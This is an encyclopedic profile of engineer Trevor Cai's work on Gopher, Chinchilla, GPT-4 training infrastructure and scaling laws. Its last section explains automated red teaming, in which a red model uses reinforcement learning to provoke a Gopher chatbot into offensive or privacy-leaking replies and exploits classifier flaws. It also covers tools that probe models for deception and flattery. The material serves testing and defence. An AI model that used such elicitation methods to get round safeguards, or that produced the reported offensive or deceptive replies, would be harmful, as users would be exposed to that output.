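# Trevor Cai: work on training large language models at DeepMind and OpenAI

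## Who is Trevor Cai, and what is known of the career?

Trevor Cai is an engineer who has helped train large language models, first at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, and then at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Cai is third author of DeepMind's paper on its 2021 language model Gopher and a co-author of the 2022 Chinchilla paper, on how to split a computing budget between model size and the amount of training text. Cai also co-wrote a DeepMind paper on using one language model to search another for faults. OpenAI later named Cai as one of the leads on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

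Nearly all of this information comes from author lists, a long page of credits and one set of conference slides. These sources are good evidence of which projects Cai worked on and roughly when, but much weaker evidence of what Cai personally did, because every project had a large team.

Trevor Cai has worked on training large language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or fragments of words). In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers in its network, so that later predictions are slightly better. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. The total arithmetic used in training is called the training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

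Training a large language model takes too much arithmetic for one chip to finish in a useful time. *Predictable Scaling and Infrastructure* (Cai, 2024) describes the recipe for ChatGPT as training a transformer, the standard network design for text, on a large cluster of synchronized accelerators. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a GPU or Google's TPU. Most of Cai's credits at OpenAI are for making such clusters work as a single fast, reliable computer throughout a training run.

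This side of the work gets less attention than the design of the models, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a large focus of the project was building training infrastructure that behaves predictably at very different scales. Tuning a model of that size by trial and error at full scale would be too expensive, so engineers tune small models and expect the large run to behave the same way. OpenAI forecast some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used between 1,000 and 10,000 times less compute. Faults that appeared only when the cluster ran at full size would presumably have made the forecast unreliable.

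### DeepMind

Neither the papers nor the credits nor the slides give Cai's education or first jobs, so the documented career starts with publications.

The earliest relevant paper is the 2019 *Nature* article on AlphaStar, which an automatic bibliography lists under the name Trevor Cai. AlphaStar is DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players command armies and see only part of the map. It reached Grandmaster level, the top league of human play, partly through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which versions of the program play one another and training strengthens whatever tends to win. This is probably the same Trevor Cai, since AlphaStar and the later papers came from the same laboratory. If so, Cai's work with DeepMind began in 2019 or earlier. But the bibliography groups papers by name, so neither the match nor the starting date is certain.

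The record is more certain from December 2021, when the Gopher paper came out. *Trevor Cai* has four entries for 2022, but they cover three pieces of research, because the Chinchilla study appears both as a preprint and, under a different title, as a conference paper. The other two are the fault-finding paper and a study of scaling laws for "routed" language models, which send each token through only part of the network. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. By 2022, Cai's name was on three papers about what happens as language models grow, including the Gopher paper, and one about their faults.

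### The move to OpenAI

No document gives the date Cai moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. The Chinchilla preprint came out in March 2022 and OpenAI published the GPT-4 credits in March 2023, so Cai probably moved between those dates.

Both limits on the date of Cai's move from DeepMind to OpenAI are imprecise. A paper can appear months after the work behind it, sometimes after a contributor has left, so the March 2022 date does not prove that Cai was still at DeepMind. The conference versions from later in 2022 are even weaker evidence, because their dates mostly reflect the conference schedule. March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, is certainly too late for the move. OpenAI credits Cai with work on the model's pretraining, and after pretraining the company still had to fine-tune it on human feedback and have more than 50 outside experts test it for weaknesses. Cai must have arrived well before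 the release, so 2022 is the likelier year.

OpenAI was already using Cai's earlier research from DeepMind. It cites both the Gopher and Chinchilla papers, the latter as one of five sources for the idea that a well-trained model's final error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with Chinchilla, and Cai had by then worked on both models. It translated MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, into 26 languages. In most of them, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 scored higher than Chinchilla had in English.

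### The GPT-4 credits

GPT-4 takes text and images as input and produces text. On a simulated bar exam it scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. Those results were remarkable in 2023 but are far behind those of the best models of late 2026.

OpenAI split the report's credits into six main parts (pretraining, long context, vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation, deployment) instead of using an ordinary author list. Within each part, it listed core contributors, most of them with a title, and then the people who worked on particular tasks. Cai's name appears seven times, all under pretraining and vision.

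| Part of the project | Cai's credit | People with that credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Throughput lead | 1 |
| Pretraining | Distributed training infrastructure | 14 |
| Pretraining | Training run babysitting | 24 |
| Vision | Execution lead | 1 |
| Vision | Distributed training infrastructure | 12 |
| Vision | Hardware correctness | 4 |
| Vision | Training run babysitting | 9 |

Cai comes first on several of these lists only because OpenAI sorted them alphabetically. Cai was one of only four people who held a named lead role in both pretraining and vision, along with Chris Hesse, Mikhail Pavlov and Amin Tootoonchian.

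OpenAI printed the titles without job descriptions, so their meaning has to come from ordinary engineering usage and, in places, from Cai's later slides.

**Throughput lead.** Throughput is the amount of training data a cluster processes per second, which determines how long a run takes and therefore what it costs. In a hypothetical example, a run over one trillion tokens takes about eleven and a half days at one million tokens per second. Slowing to 800,000 tokens per second would occupy the whole cluster for about three more days.

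Chips lose time when they wait for data or for results from other chips, or when they run code that leaves part of the chip idle. A throughput lead looks for these losses and removes them, or gets the people responsible for that part of the system to do so. On GPT-4, those people had their own titles. Phil Tillet, for example, led work on Triton, a programming language for writing fast GPU code, and Tootoonchian led work on networking and on how to spread the model over the machines.

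**Distributed training infrastructure** is the software that divides one training job among many accelerator chips. Cai mentions combining "many forms of data and model parallelism". Data parallelism runs several copies of the model, each on different text, while model parallelism splits a model too big for one chip across several.

In rough outline, each step of the synchronous training that Cai describes begins with every copy of the model processing its share of the batch and calculating how its parameters should change. The copies then combine their results over the network and all apply the same change. The next step can't start until every copy has finished, so one slow machine can hold up the entire cluster. Such delays reduce throughput, so it makes sense that the throughput lead is on this list.

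OpenAI lists Cai for hardware correctness on the vision side only; Michael Petrov led it for pretraining. People doing this work test chips, track down the faulty ones and take them out of service. Some faults stop a chip or raise an error. Silent data corruption is worse, because the chip produces a wrong result without raising an error. In synchronous training, that result goes into the pooled update and from there into every copy of the model, and the evidence may be gone by the time anyone notices a problem with the run. Cai called such faults "disturbingly common" in 2024. They do not always recur on demand, even after engineers have isolated the suspect GPU, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Keynote on Building Scalable AI Infrastructure* (2024).

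**Training run babysitting** is an informal name for watching over a long training run. The people on watch check that the model's error keeps falling, notice when a machine drops out, and decide whether to carry on or restart from a saved copy of the model. According to Cai, failures among the optical links between machines in a large cluster come minutes apart. That figure describes clusters as Cai saw them in 2024, not necessarily the one that trained GPT-4. Twenty-four people are named for pretraining alone, so the duty seems to have been shared. They include several of the project's most senior people, among them Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jakub Pachocki, the overall lead for pretraining.

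**Execution lead, vision** is the vaguest of the titles. It usually means the person who turns a plan into a finished run by keeping track of what has to happen in which order, who is doing it, and what is blocking it. Four other people were overall co-leads of the vision team, one of whom also led the research and another the engineering, and Casey Chu had led the first prototype. So Cai did not head the vision effort and, going by the credits, did not originate its design. Cai is also missing from the team's list for architecture research. The role seems to have been delivery, which fits with Cai's place on the vision lists for infrastructure, hardware and babysitting.

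The vision work let GPT-4 read photographs, diagrams and screenshots. It made little difference to the model's scores on most of the exams OpenAI reported. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam with or without vision, but vision raised its score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, from 157 to 163 out of 170.

OpenAI does not list Cai under reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation or deployment, or in the pretraining lists for data and for optimization and architecture. Mo Bavarian and Benjamin Sokolowsky co-led capability prediction. Cai later gave a public talk on predictable scaling that used GPT-4's forecasts as its main example, which could suggest that Cai led that work. The credits support only the narrower claim that Cai helped build and run the systems whose predictable behaviour the forecasts relied on.

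OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. As a result, there is no published figure for the model's throughput, and no way to tell how much of it was due to Cai, the rest of the team, or Microsoft, whose Azure cloud division helped design and manage the infrastructure.

### After GPT-4

The next firm date in Cai's career is 26 August 2024. The programme of Hot Chips (2024), an annual conference for computer chip designers, lists "Trevor Cai, OpenAI" as giving the first of its two keynotes that day, an hour-long talk on scaling and infrastructure. Victor Peng of the chipmaker AMD gave the other keynote. Cai was therefore still at OpenAI about seventeen months after GPT-4's release.

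Neither the programme nor the slides give a job title, so it is unclear whether Cai's position had changed since GPT-4. An affiliation from August 2024 also does not show where Cai works in December 2026.

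## What did Cai's DeepMind papers show about training large models?

OpenAI published Cai's credits on GPT-4 but almost nothing about how it trained the model. DeepMind's Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021), describes the hardware, the methods, some mistakes and who worked on what, so it is the best evidence of what Cai did as an engineer.

### Gopher and Cai's part in it

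DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. It also trained five smaller models, from 44 million to 7.1 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. The team tested the models on 152 tasks. Other language models already had published scores on 124 of these tasks, and Gopher beat the best of those scores on 100.

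The models were all trained on the same data, so the team could isolate the effect of size and the extra compute that goes with it. Gopher did over 25% better than the best of the smaller models on 79 of the 152 tasks, and no better on 16. Size helped most on tasks in medicine, science and the humanities, and much less on those in mathematics and logic.

The paper's list of contributions names Cai under 13 headings. Cai is listed first for model parallelism and hardware efficiency, and is the only person listed for compute usage, which covers how much arithmetic the training required and how the chips' time was spent. Geoffrey Irving and Cai are the two people listed for low-precision training. Cai also appears under the design of the model and training strategies, pipelining, checkpointing (saving copies of the model during a run), fine-tuning and several others, but not under dataset development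 or any of the benchmark, toxicity or bias work. Unlike OpenAI's lists, these are not alphabetical, so being listed first probably means something, although the paper doesn't explain the order.

DeepMind built Gopher's code on Haiku (2020), a neural-network library. The Gopher paper's references list T. Cai second among Haiku's four authors. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, so Cai was probably working on it a year before the paper came out.

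### Fitting Gopher onto the chips

DeepMind trained Gopher on TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's accelerators, with 16 GiB of memory per core. Each of the model's 280 billion parameters took two bytes. The optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into parameter changes, kept two running averages for every parameter, at four bytes each. That makes ten bytes per parameter, or about 2.5 TiB in total, so storing the parameters and averages alone would take at least 160 cores, with no room left for the calculations.

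Data parallelism alone does not solve this, since it needs several complete copies of the model. DeepMind combined it with four other techniques.

Optimiser-state partitioning avoids storing the same running averages, which make up four fifths of the 2.5 TiB, in every copy of the model. Each copy keeps only a slice of them, updates the matching slice of the parameters, and gets the other parameter slices from the other copies.

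Model parallelism splits the large matrices inside each layer, so several chips share every multiplication. The chips have to exchange partial results at each layer, which is only practical over fast links. TPUs have such links within a "pod" of up to 1,024 chips.

Rematerialisation saves memory by repeating some calculations. Training runs the network forwards to make predictions, then backwards to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes too much memory, so the chips discard many of them and recalculate them when needed. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so repeating the forward pass raises the total from three units to four, an increase of about 33%.

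Gopher ran on 4,096 chips, the equivalent of four full pods, and used pipelining between pods because the network there was slower than the links inside them. Each stage of a pipeline holds a block of consecutive layers and passes on only the output of its last layer, so little data moves between pods. The drawback is idle time at the start and end of each batch, while later stages wait for work to arrive and earlier ones wait for it to come back.

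Rae and colleagues measured what all this cost:

| Use of accelerator time in training Gopher | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Main matrix multiplications | 51% |
| Rematerialisation | 17% |
| Pipelining | 9% |
| Attention (relating each token to earlier ones) | 8% |
| Model parallelism | 7% |
| Optimiser, including traffic between copies of the model | 3% |
| Other | 5% |

Only about three fifths of the training time went on running the network. The paper calls rematerialisation an "immense tax" and suggests smarter scheduling or chips with more memory. These shares are for batches of six million tokens. Pipelining and the optimiser took roughly twice the share with the three-million-token batches that DeepMind used earlier in the run. The run processed 300 billion tokens in 920 hours, or about 90,000 tokens per second. A throughput lead works to raise that figure, so Cai was already doing much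 of the job before having the title at OpenAI.

### Tiny updates that disappeared

One of the paper's most useful findings came too late for Gopher. To save memory and time, the team stored the parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers but only two or three significant digits. Many training updates are so small that rounding can erase them. For example, adding 0.001 to 1.00 and rounding to two decimal places gives 1.00, no matter how many times this is repeated.

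The team used stochastic rounding to prevent this. The chip rounds up or down at random, with the closer value more likely, so 1.001 becomes 1.01 one time in ten and 1.00 otherwise. The rounding errors should average out. But later analysis showed that many of Gopher's parameters had gone many steps without changing, which hurt the model's performance. In tests on a 417-million-parameter model, stochastic rounding beat ordinary rounding but did worse than full 32-bit training.

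The solution was to keep a 32-bit copy of the parameters for the updates and use 16-bit versions for everything else. This matched full 32-bit training and ran 1.4 times as fast. It needed only slightly more memory, because partitioning spreads the extra copy over many chips. Cai, Jordan Hoffmann and Erich Elsen are credited with this finding, which DeepMind applied to Chinchilla.

Cai also worked on tests of Adafactor, an optimiser that uses less memory than Adam, the one used to train Gopher. The tests led to a similar lesson. Smaller models, including one with 1.4 billion parameters, trained well with Adafactor, but training became unstable at 7.1 billion, a problem that tests on small models alone would have missed.

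### Chinchilla: how big should a model be?

Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, which was typical for the time. GPT-3 was trained on the same number, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion. As developers got more compute, they used it to train bigger models and used hardly any of it to train on more text. The main justification was a set of scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020. They estimated that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times as much text.

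In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked again how to split a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training text to get the lowest loss, the standard measure of a model's error in predicting the next token. They trained over 400 models and estimated the answer in three ways. Cai is the fifth author and is not among the four people the paper marks as equal contributors.

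One method compared training curves. The team trained each size of model, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths of time. It then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.

Another approach was to fix the compute budget. For each of nine budgets, the team trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run used the same amount of compute. At each budget, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because very small models can't learn enough and very large ones use up the compute after too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss.

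The last was to fit a single formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited training data. The published fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

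Finding the best split from the formula also requires the compute used by a run, C, which is commonly approximated as 6 × N × D floating-point operations. This counts two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. For a given C, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, where a little more compute would help equally whether it was used for a larger model or more text. The best N therefore grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute.

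| Estimate | Best number of parameters grows as | Best number of tokens grows as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

So parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. Ten times the compute calls for about three times as many of each.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its models and measured some losses partway through runs, when the rate was still high. A model's loss is higher at that point than if its schedule had ended there, so the earlier work underestimated how well short runs could do.

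The new estimates implied that Gopher was much too big for its budget, and that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The approximation shows how close the two budgets were:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, at about 1 token per parameter.
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, at 20 tokens per parameter.

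(More detailed counts for Gopher are higher: 5.76 × 10²³ is the budget that Hoffmann and colleagues used in their projections, and Rae and colleagues give 6.31 × 10²³ with practical overheads such as rematerialisation.)

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. It scored 67.6% on the exam questions of MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. It averaged 65.1% against 54.4% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language and reasoning tests, and scored 82.3% against 71.6% on a high-school reading exam. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it needed much less compute to run.

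Some of Chinchilla's lead probably came from changes other than the balance of model size and training text. It also had a better optimiser, a slightly different tokeniser and the 32-bit copy of its parameters. On a 680-million-parameter model, the team found that the changes to the optimiser and number format alone improved results. There were also only two large runs to compare, though the smaller experiments support the same conclusion. At 10²¹ FLOP, for instance, a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized by the new method beat a 4.7-billion-parameter one sized by Kaplan's.

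### What has happened to the 20-to-1 rule

The fitted formula had always disagreed with the other estimates. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, not the 20 that DeepMind used. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found the reason by reconstructing 245 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the DeepMind paper's graphs, leaving out five outliers and fitting the formula again.

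The paper's published numbers did not fit its data, partly because of rounding and partly because of a mistake in the fitting. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. DeepMind's software also averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the fitting algorithm stopped too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this mistake. It also explains the paper's implausibly narrow error margins, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

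The corrected formula is L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366, and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter. The correction makes the formula agree with the other two estimates, which supports the paper's main result. By this formula, Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Its predicted loss is 2.00, including 0.05 from limited size and 0.13 from limited data. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, with about 0.08 from each.

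The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is much less certain than the usual rule of thumb suggests. Besiroglu and colleagues find that ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter fit the data for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. They also cite work by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in which better data lowered the best ratio.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, examined another weakness in the Chinchilla paper, whose parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives for the same model designs. Refitting with three different sets of counts still gave a ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter. Adding a constant to every count affects the result more, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones and makes the best ratio drift as compute grows. Part of the disagreement with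 Kaplan's team also comes from how parameters are counted, specifically whether to include those that convert tokens into numbers and back.

Criticism of the methods has continued. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that choices in training and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the parabolas used for the fixed-budget estimate. *Skaling* (2026) criticizes Chinchilla's formula for treating the penalties for size and data as independent. Its own formula links the two, as Kaplan's team had done, and predicts losses more accurately than Chinchilla's in most of its comparisons.

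Developers have moved even further from the old habit of training huge models on little text, to reduce the cost of running the finished model, which the rule of 20 tokens per parameter leaves out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use also has to pay for every token the model reads and writes, and that cost rises with the number of parameters, so it can make sense to train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

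A hypothetical model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 7 trillion tokens (500 per parameter), would take as much compute to train as Chinchilla. If the corrected formula still holds at such a high ratio, its loss would be about 2.00, slightly worse than Chinchilla's and level with Gopher's. But generating each token would take roughly a fifth as much compute as with Chinchilla and a twentieth as much as with Gopher, which for a popular product would be well worth the slightly higher loss.

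### Two ways around the cost of size

Cai also co-wrote two papers on adding capacity to a model without a matching rise in computation. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, with Cai as ninth author, studied networks that keep many versions of some layers, known as experts, and send each token through only one of them. Adding experts increases the number of parameters but leaves the computation per token almost unchanged. The team trained 168 models, with up to 512 experts, and fitted a law that predicts loss from the number of experts and the number of parameters each token uses. They used the law to calculate an "effective parameter count", the size of an ordinary model that would perform equally well. Routing helped at every size they tried, but less as models grew. The law predicted that the best of three routing techniques would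 stop helping at 937 billion parameters per token, and the others at 85 and 83 billion. These limits deserve little weight because every model was trained on 130 billion tokens regardless of its size, a practice that the Chinchilla paper discredited a month later. Clark and colleagues expected the limits to rise with more training text.

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a model that looks up text to help it make predictions. Cai is the fourth author, though the automatic bibliography *Trevor Cai* omits the paper. RETRO splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it searches a database of nearly 2 trillion tokens for similar passages, then uses them and the text that followed them in the original documents to predict the next chunk. With 7.5 billion parameters, RETRO performed about as well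 as GPT-3, which is over 20 times bigger, on the Pile, a large collection of test texts. It also beat two other large models, Gopher and Jurassic-1, on most of the Pile's subsets. Some of the advantage came from copying, since a model with access to its training data can look up any test passage that also appears there. To avoid this, the team tested RETRO on Wikipedia articles that people had written or heavily edited in September 2021, after DeepMind had collected the database. Retrieval still helped at every model size.

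## How did the red-teaming paper use one model to test another?

In February 2022, two months after the Gopher paper, Cai and eight co-authors published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022), in which they had a second language model write test questions for a chatbot built on Gopher. Red teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system behave badly, so that its developers can fix the faults. At the time, people did most of this work by hand.

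"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" gives Tay as an example of what testers can miss. Microsoft took the chatbot down in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not this one. Using a model to write test questions makes such gaps less likely because it can write far more than a team of people can.

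Cai is the fourth of the paper's nine authors. According to the contribution statement at the end, Ethan Perez led the research and experiments, and Geoffrey Irving supervised. Cai is listed as one of seven people who designed and wrote the code for reinforcement learning, the most elaborate of the four ways the team generated questions. The statement does not break down their individual contributions. The reinforcement learning work was partly a memory problem of the kind Cai had worked on for Gopher. To train a model with 280 billion parameters this way, the team froze the first 64 of its 80 layers, stored numbers in 16 bits and spread the networks over 128 TPUv3 machines.

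### Question, reply, verdict

A "red" language model writes a question, the target chatbot replies, and a classifier estimates the probability that the reply is harmful. The team then studies the questions that drew harmful replies.

The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, which is ordinary Gopher with text placed before every conversation. The text describes a "respectful, polite and inclusive" assistant and gives a sample dialogue. Gopher also wrote the questions. The classifier was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher that the team trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots into saying offensive things. A reply counted as offensive if the classifier gave at least a 50% probability that it was.

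The procedure doesn't require access to the target's parameters, so it works on other chatbots. It also works with other detectors, such as the simple pattern-matching rule the team used to look for leaked US social security numbers.

### Four ways to write the questions

**Zero-shot generation** needs no examples. The team gave Gopher the words "List of questions to ask someone:" followed by the number 1, and let it continue. Repeating this produced half a million different questions, many of them ordinary small talk. The questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%.

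**Few-shot generation** adds five of those questions to the prompt as examples. The team chose them at random with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and T was 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1.

**Supervised learning** trains the red model on the zero-shot questions that had worked. The team went through them only once, to preserve variety.

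**Reinforcement learning** starts from the supervised model. The model writes a question and receives a reward of −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.7 when r is 50% and 4.6 when r is 99%. A second part of the network predicts the reward, and training makes a question more likely if its reward was higher than predicted. Without a constraint, the model tends to end up repeating one successful question, so the team added a penalty for moving away from the supervised model's choice of words. The penalty has a weight of α and the reward part of the training objective has a weight of 1 − α, so lowering α lets the model move further from the supervised model to increase its reward.

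| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Three-word sequences that are unique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

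Each step towards more offensive replies also made the questions less varied. At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" They repeatedly exploited one real fault, which was that the chatbot played along with questions about getting away with things. The 42.3% is therefore a poor measure of how often the chatbot gave offensive replies in general. The zero-shot figure is a better one, although Gopher's questions are not a sample of what real users ask.

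The paper compared 2,598 human-written questions that opened conversations in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset with the same number from each automated method. Reinforcement learning at α = 0.4 roughly matched the people, drawing slightly more offensive replies with slightly less variety. But more than a third of the human questions were themselves offensive, which makes offensive replies to them less surprising. The automated questions exposed more of the odder failures. For example, when one asked what the chatbot's dream life looked like, it replied, "If I told you that, I'd have to kill you." Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human dataset.

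The model that wrote the questions could be smaller than the one it tested. Zero-shot questions from a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time. Few-shot generation raised that rate to as much as 13.4% with no loss of variety, though 36% of those questions were also offensive.

### What else the tests found

Some of the failures had a clear fix. The chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people, which the team found 546 times in Gopher's training text. Developers could delete the joke from that text before training the next model.

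The team also checked the half-million zero-shot replies for copied training data, meaning any run of 13 consecutive words that also appeared in the training text. It found copying in 1,709 replies, about one in 300. In 106 of them the question had asked for a quotation, which is fairly harmless. In another, the chatbot presented a blogger's favourite books as its own favourites. Even passages that occurred only once in the training text could be copied, as happened in 821 replies.

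Developers now usually measure memorisation more directly. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google took more than 700,000 documents from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google's detector found no personal information in the text that the Gemini 2 models had memorised. The DeepMind count instead measures what leaks in casual conversation, when nobody is trying to extract a particular document.

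Perez and colleagues could aim the questions at a particular fault by changing the opening prompt. They generated 100,000 questions about phone numbers and got 3,206 replies that contained a phone number. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 were in the training text, including about 200 helplines. The chatbot sometimes gave a hospital's number as its own. The equivalent test for home addresses produced one address, which was apparently invented.

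In another experiment, the red model listed groups of people and wrote questions about them, to find groups that the chatbot insulted more than others. The chatbot was often offensive about white men and favourable about Jains and Sufi Muslims, which the team attributed to the wording of its prompt. The list also included gnomes and "people who like brunch", so a person still had to review the results.

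Finally, the team had the two models hold whole conversations, 4,000 for each method. When the red model tried to provoke the chatbot, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on, and each one made the next more likely. The team advised ending such conversations early.

### Where the method is weak

A red model generates questions mostly about subjects common in its training text, so other subjects get little testing. Perez and colleagues generated questions in bulk partly to compensate for this. They also saw an advantage in having Gopher test itself, because a model that has memorised someone's email address may also generate questions about that person. But testing a model with itself could mean that the tester and the target have the same blind spots. Finding no failures is evidence only about the kinds of question the red model generated.

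The classifier is a bigger worry. It was right 84.5% of the time on the human dataset, and people did not confirm the 18,444 replies it flagged as offensive. The team found that it mistakenly rated the red model's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In its training data a provocative human always spoke first, so it had learned to associate odd-numbered turns with offence. Putting "Hello" at the start of the conversation moved the questions to even-numbered turns, and the gap disappeared. Reinforcement learning makes errors like this more dangerous, because it rewards whatever the classifier scores highly, whether or not the reply is harmful.

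Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, object to the need for an existing classifier. They argue that if developers can already detect a harm automatically, they can filter it out of the training text or the replies, so red teaming adds little. The harder problem is finding harms that nobody has defined yet. Their method samples a wide range of the model's output, has people label the samples, and uses the labelled data to train a new classifier before reinforcement learning begins.

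Casper and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3, looking for false statements. A classifier built from an existing dataset of true and false claims labelled 95% of the replies false, but most were toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. With a classifier trained on 20,000 of the model's own statements, the questions led to political claims like those common in misinformation, and the classifier labelled 74% of the replies false, up from 30% in the original samples. Like the 95%, the 74% depends on the classifier being right, and in validation this one had identified only 44% of commonly known falsehoods. The experiment is better evidence that the problem exists than that they solved it.

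Their objection is right about harms that nobody has anticipated. Perez and colleagues themselves note that a hate-speech classifier will not detect misinformation. The objection is less convincing for known harms. A filter can stop a bad reply from reaching the user, but it doesn't reveal that the prompt is skewing how the chatbot talks about different groups. A filter that is wrong 15% of the time would also block many harmless replies. Perez and colleagues also call their method a complement to manual testing and say it should not be expected to find every oversight.

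Manual testing also has gaps. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get bad behaviour out of Anthropic's models. About 80% of the attempts came from roughly 50 people, so the variety of attacks depended heavily on what those people thought of. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each, so half a million conversations would cost $750,000 to $950,000. The workers' conversations went beyond a single question and reply, and they found subtler problems, such as non-violent unethical advice. The DeepMind method also depended on human labour, since people wrote and labelled the conversations that trained its classifier.

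### Automated testing since 2022

The three-part arrangement is now common. Google cites the 2022 paper in its Gemini 2.5 report and says on its *Responsibility & Safety* page that automated red teaming is core to its security strategy for Gemini. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which an "auditor" model tests a target and a "judge" model scores the result. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and over many turns the auditor plays the users and simulates any software the target tries to use. In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models to look for faults such as deception and flattery.

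Petri's judge is a general-purpose language model that works from written criteria, so checking for a new kind of fault takes a description instead of thousands of labelled examples. This partly answers Casper's objection, although someone still has to think of the fault. It also makes the results depend heavily on the judge, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists the reliability of automated judging as a major challenge.

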